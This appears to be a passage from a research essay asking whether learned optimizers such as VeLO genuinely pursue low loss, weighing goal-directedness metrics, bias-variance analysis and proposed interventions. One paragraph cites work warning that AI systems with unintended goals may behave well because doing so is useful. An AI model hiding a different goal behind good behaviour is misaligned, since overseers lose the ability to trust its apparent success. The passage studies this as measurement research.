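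On a task of separating points arranged in two spirals, SGD without momentum got stuck. The learned optimizer got past that point but was less reliable later. After 50,000 steps, the guarded version, which combines the two, had a clearly lower loss than either. On a similar task with circles, though, the guarded version became unstable late in the run. By then the losses were so low that ten batches were too few to tell reliably which copy was better, and using more batches fixed the problem.

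The guarded system responds to its own failure by comparing outcomes and changing its means when they stop working, so it pursues low loss by the definition used here. But the response comes from the guard, not the learned rule. The learned rule receives only gradients, and Vítků and colleagues' comparison shows that the same θ diverges without the guard. The guarded system's response is therefore no evidence that the learned rule pursues low loss.

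With VeLO, the learned rule itself responds to the validation loss, because θ determines how the updates change and no separate program overrides them.

### Measuring performance against ability

A failure to respond is evidence of a missing goal only if the optimizer could have responded. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, faced a similar problem with language models, which may do badly at a task because they can't do it or because they don't fully use the abilities they have. Their measure of goal-directedness is

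(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the best score that a system with the same abilities could get. A result of 1 means the system made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task poorly.

Everitt and colleagues estimate R* by splitting a task into parts and measuring each part separately. In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but every measurement is noisy. The team asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. If the model built shorter towers than the simulated builder, it wasn't using its full ability to measure.

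Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short in this way on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

To apply this to VeLO, researchers would need to measure separately the abilities involved in responding to divergence. They could train a small classifier to detect a rising loss from the LSTM's memory. They could also check whether VeLO takes small enough steps on other tasks, and whether it takes smaller steps on familiar tasks when the loss inputs rise. From these measurements, they could estimate the loss VeLO would reach on the new task if it used all these abilities together.

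Suppose this estimate is 2, random updates lead to a loss of 5, and VeLO reaches 3. Its score is (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. If the run diverges to a loss of 14, the score is −3. Everitt and colleagues describe negative scores as a kind of "anti-goal-directedness", which would be misleading here because an update rule can do much worse than random updates just by taking steps that are in the right direction but too long.

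A more basic difficulty is that combining abilities is itself an ability. VeLO might be able to detect a rising loss and to take small steps, yet be unable to take smaller steps in response to a rising loss on an unfamiliar network. Everitt and colleagues' measure would count this as a lack of goal-directedness, while a defender of VeLO would call it a lack of skill. The measure is still useful because the defender must then say which skill is missing, and someone can test for that skill on its own.

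Looking inside a learned optimizer is worthwhile even when it performs well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success is an increasingly weak sign that an AI system has the intended goal, because systems with other goals may find it useful to behave well. Low final loss is also a weak sign that a learned optimizer pursues low loss, for the simpler reason that a rule with no goal can produce it.

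### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach is to ask whether a system makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance is the scatter of the attempts around their average. Bias is interpreted as consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance as a failure to act consistently.

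In one experiment, the team trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to act as optimizers by imitating a hand-written one, which always moved 0.005 downhill. The loss was bowl-shaped, with four variables, and was 50 times as steep in one direction as in another. Each transformer received the current position as a string of digits and had to produce the next update in the same form. The team then let the transformers run on their own updates for 2,048 steps, from 4,096 starting points.

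Larger transformers got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective faster than they learn to act on it over a long sequence of steps. If learned optimizers behaved the same way, that would support the view that they pursue low loss with limited competence.

But the experiment doesn't establish that the transformers had an objective. Training rewarded them for copying updates, not for reaching a low loss, and they received neither the loss nor the gradient. A transformer could do well by learning which update belongs to each position in this one bowl. A shaped rule like this can make either consistent or inconsistent errors.

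The variance calculation is also a problem. The transformers always chose the most probable digit, so the scatter in their results had to come from the different starting points. The one-weight optimizer from the previous section shows the possible effect. At a curvature of 6, it multiplies φ by −1.4 at every step. After ten steps, a run that starts at 1 ends at 28.9, and a run that starts at −1 ends at −28.9. Their average is 0, which is the minimum, so the bias is zero and all of the error is variance.

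Yet this optimizer makes the same mistake every time. At a curvature of 6, the ideal step is about 0.17 (1/6) times the gradient, but the optimizer always uses 0.4, so its error in step size is all bias. The same two runs therefore count as completely inconsistent if judged by their end points and completely consistent if judged by their updates.

For learned optimizers, it would be better to examine the updates. Researchers could start VeLO many times from the same weights, with the training data in different orders, and compare its step sizes with those that would have lowered the loss most. If the errors were mostly variance, that would suggest that noise overwhelms VeLO. If they were mostly bias, that would suggest that it misjudges the task in a consistent way. Neither result would show whether it pursues low loss. Bias doesn't imply a wrong goal, because an agent with the right goal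 also makes consistent errors when it misjudges the curvature.

### Putting numbers on a diverging run

The table below uses invented probabilities to show how all this affects the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two views predict a failure. The last column assumes that someone starts out thinking the two views are equally likely.

| Observation | Probability if a shaped rule | Probability if a goal-pursuer of limited competence | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of a shaped rule |
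|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run diverges | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 1.1 | 53% |
| The run diverges although the optimizer receives the rising loss and can take smaller steps | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |

The first row fits an optimizer such as the 2016 design, which has no access to the loss. If the task is unfamiliar enough, a goal-pursuer with the same inputs would fail nearly as often as a shaped rule, so divergence is almost no evidence against goal pursuit. In the second row, the goal-pursuer can save the run and usually does, so divergence is much stronger evidence.

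VeLO's divergence on the 100-million-parameter language model seems to belong in the second row, but the 0.2 assumes that a goal-pursuer would still know how to use the signal on such a large model. Let p be the probability that it would. If it can use the signal, it diverges with a probability of 0.2, and otherwise it does no better than the shaped rule, at 0.9. Its overall probability of diverging is then

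0.2p + 0.9(1 − p)

With p = 0.5 this is 0.55, and the ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.6. With p = 0.1 it is 0.83, and the ratio is again about 1.1. The overfitting experiment is some evidence that VeLO can use the signal on familiar tasks, but we can infer little from it about p on a model far larger than most of those in VeLO's meta-training.

Seeing the same failure again doesn't add much evidence either. Multiplying the ratio of 4.5 for each of two diverging runs would give about 20, but this is valid only if the runs are independent. VeLO's diverging runs on the language model had the same θ, architecture and growth in the weights. An optimizer that pursued low loss but lacked the skill to save one of these runs would probably be unable to save the others.

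### Varying the loss and the clock separately

An experiment could estimate how much VeLO's updates depend on the loss by giving VeLO false loss values. Researchers would pause a healthy run and copy the network's weights, VeLO's memory and the upcoming batches of data. One copy of the run would continue with the true loss, another with a false loss that rises, and a third with a false loss that falls. At the first step after the pause, all the copies have the same gradients, so any difference in their updates must come from the loss inputs. Later differences are harder to interpret because different updates lead to different weights, and therefore to different gradients.

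The false values should come from recordings of real runs, because a loss stuck at 1 for thousands of steps would be as unfamiliar to VeLO as a clock that has run past its end, and an odd reaction to it would prove little. Another copy should receive the recorded losses in scrambled order. Almost any neural network changes its output when its inputs change, so the test is whether a rising loss leads to updates that suit a rising loss.

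Researchers would then repeat the test with the clock set to different points in the planned run, such as a tenth, half and nine tenths of the way through. If VeLO shortened its steps whenever the loss rose, whatever the clock setting, it would be responding directly to the loss. If it did so only near the end, when its schedule shortens them anyway, the schedule would explain most of the change.

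Running the same comparisons on networks and run lengths outside the meta-training range would help to estimate p. Researchers could also hide a real failure in these runs by giving VeLO a recording of a falling loss while the run diverges. The table shows what to expect from three kinds of optimizer.

| Test | Ignores the loss | Uses the loss only in familiar conditions | Uses the loss in all conditions |
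|---|---|---|---|
| False rising loss on a familiar task | Same updates | Smaller steps | Smaller steps |
| False rising loss on an unfamiliar task | Same updates | No useful change | Smaller steps |
| Falling loss hidden over a real divergence | Same divergence | Little consistent difference | Faster or more frequent divergence |

Metz and colleagues' overfitting experiment is a version of the test in the first row, but it used a real validation loss instead of a false one. VeLO took smaller steps. Their continuation experiment changed the clock but did not change the loss inputs. The tests in the second and third rows matter most for the diverging language model, because they would show whether VeLO can still use the loss in that case.

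Even if VeLO took smaller steps in every row, a single learned reaction might explain them all. To test for more than that, researchers could multiply all of VeLO's updates by ten before applying them, without including the change in its inputs. An optimizer guided by the loss should make its own updates smaller until training recovers. The gradients would also change, and VeLO might be reacting to those, so the test needs a second run in which VeLO receives recorded loss values that don't show the rise. If VeLO compensated just as well in that run, the gradients would be enough to explain its recovery.
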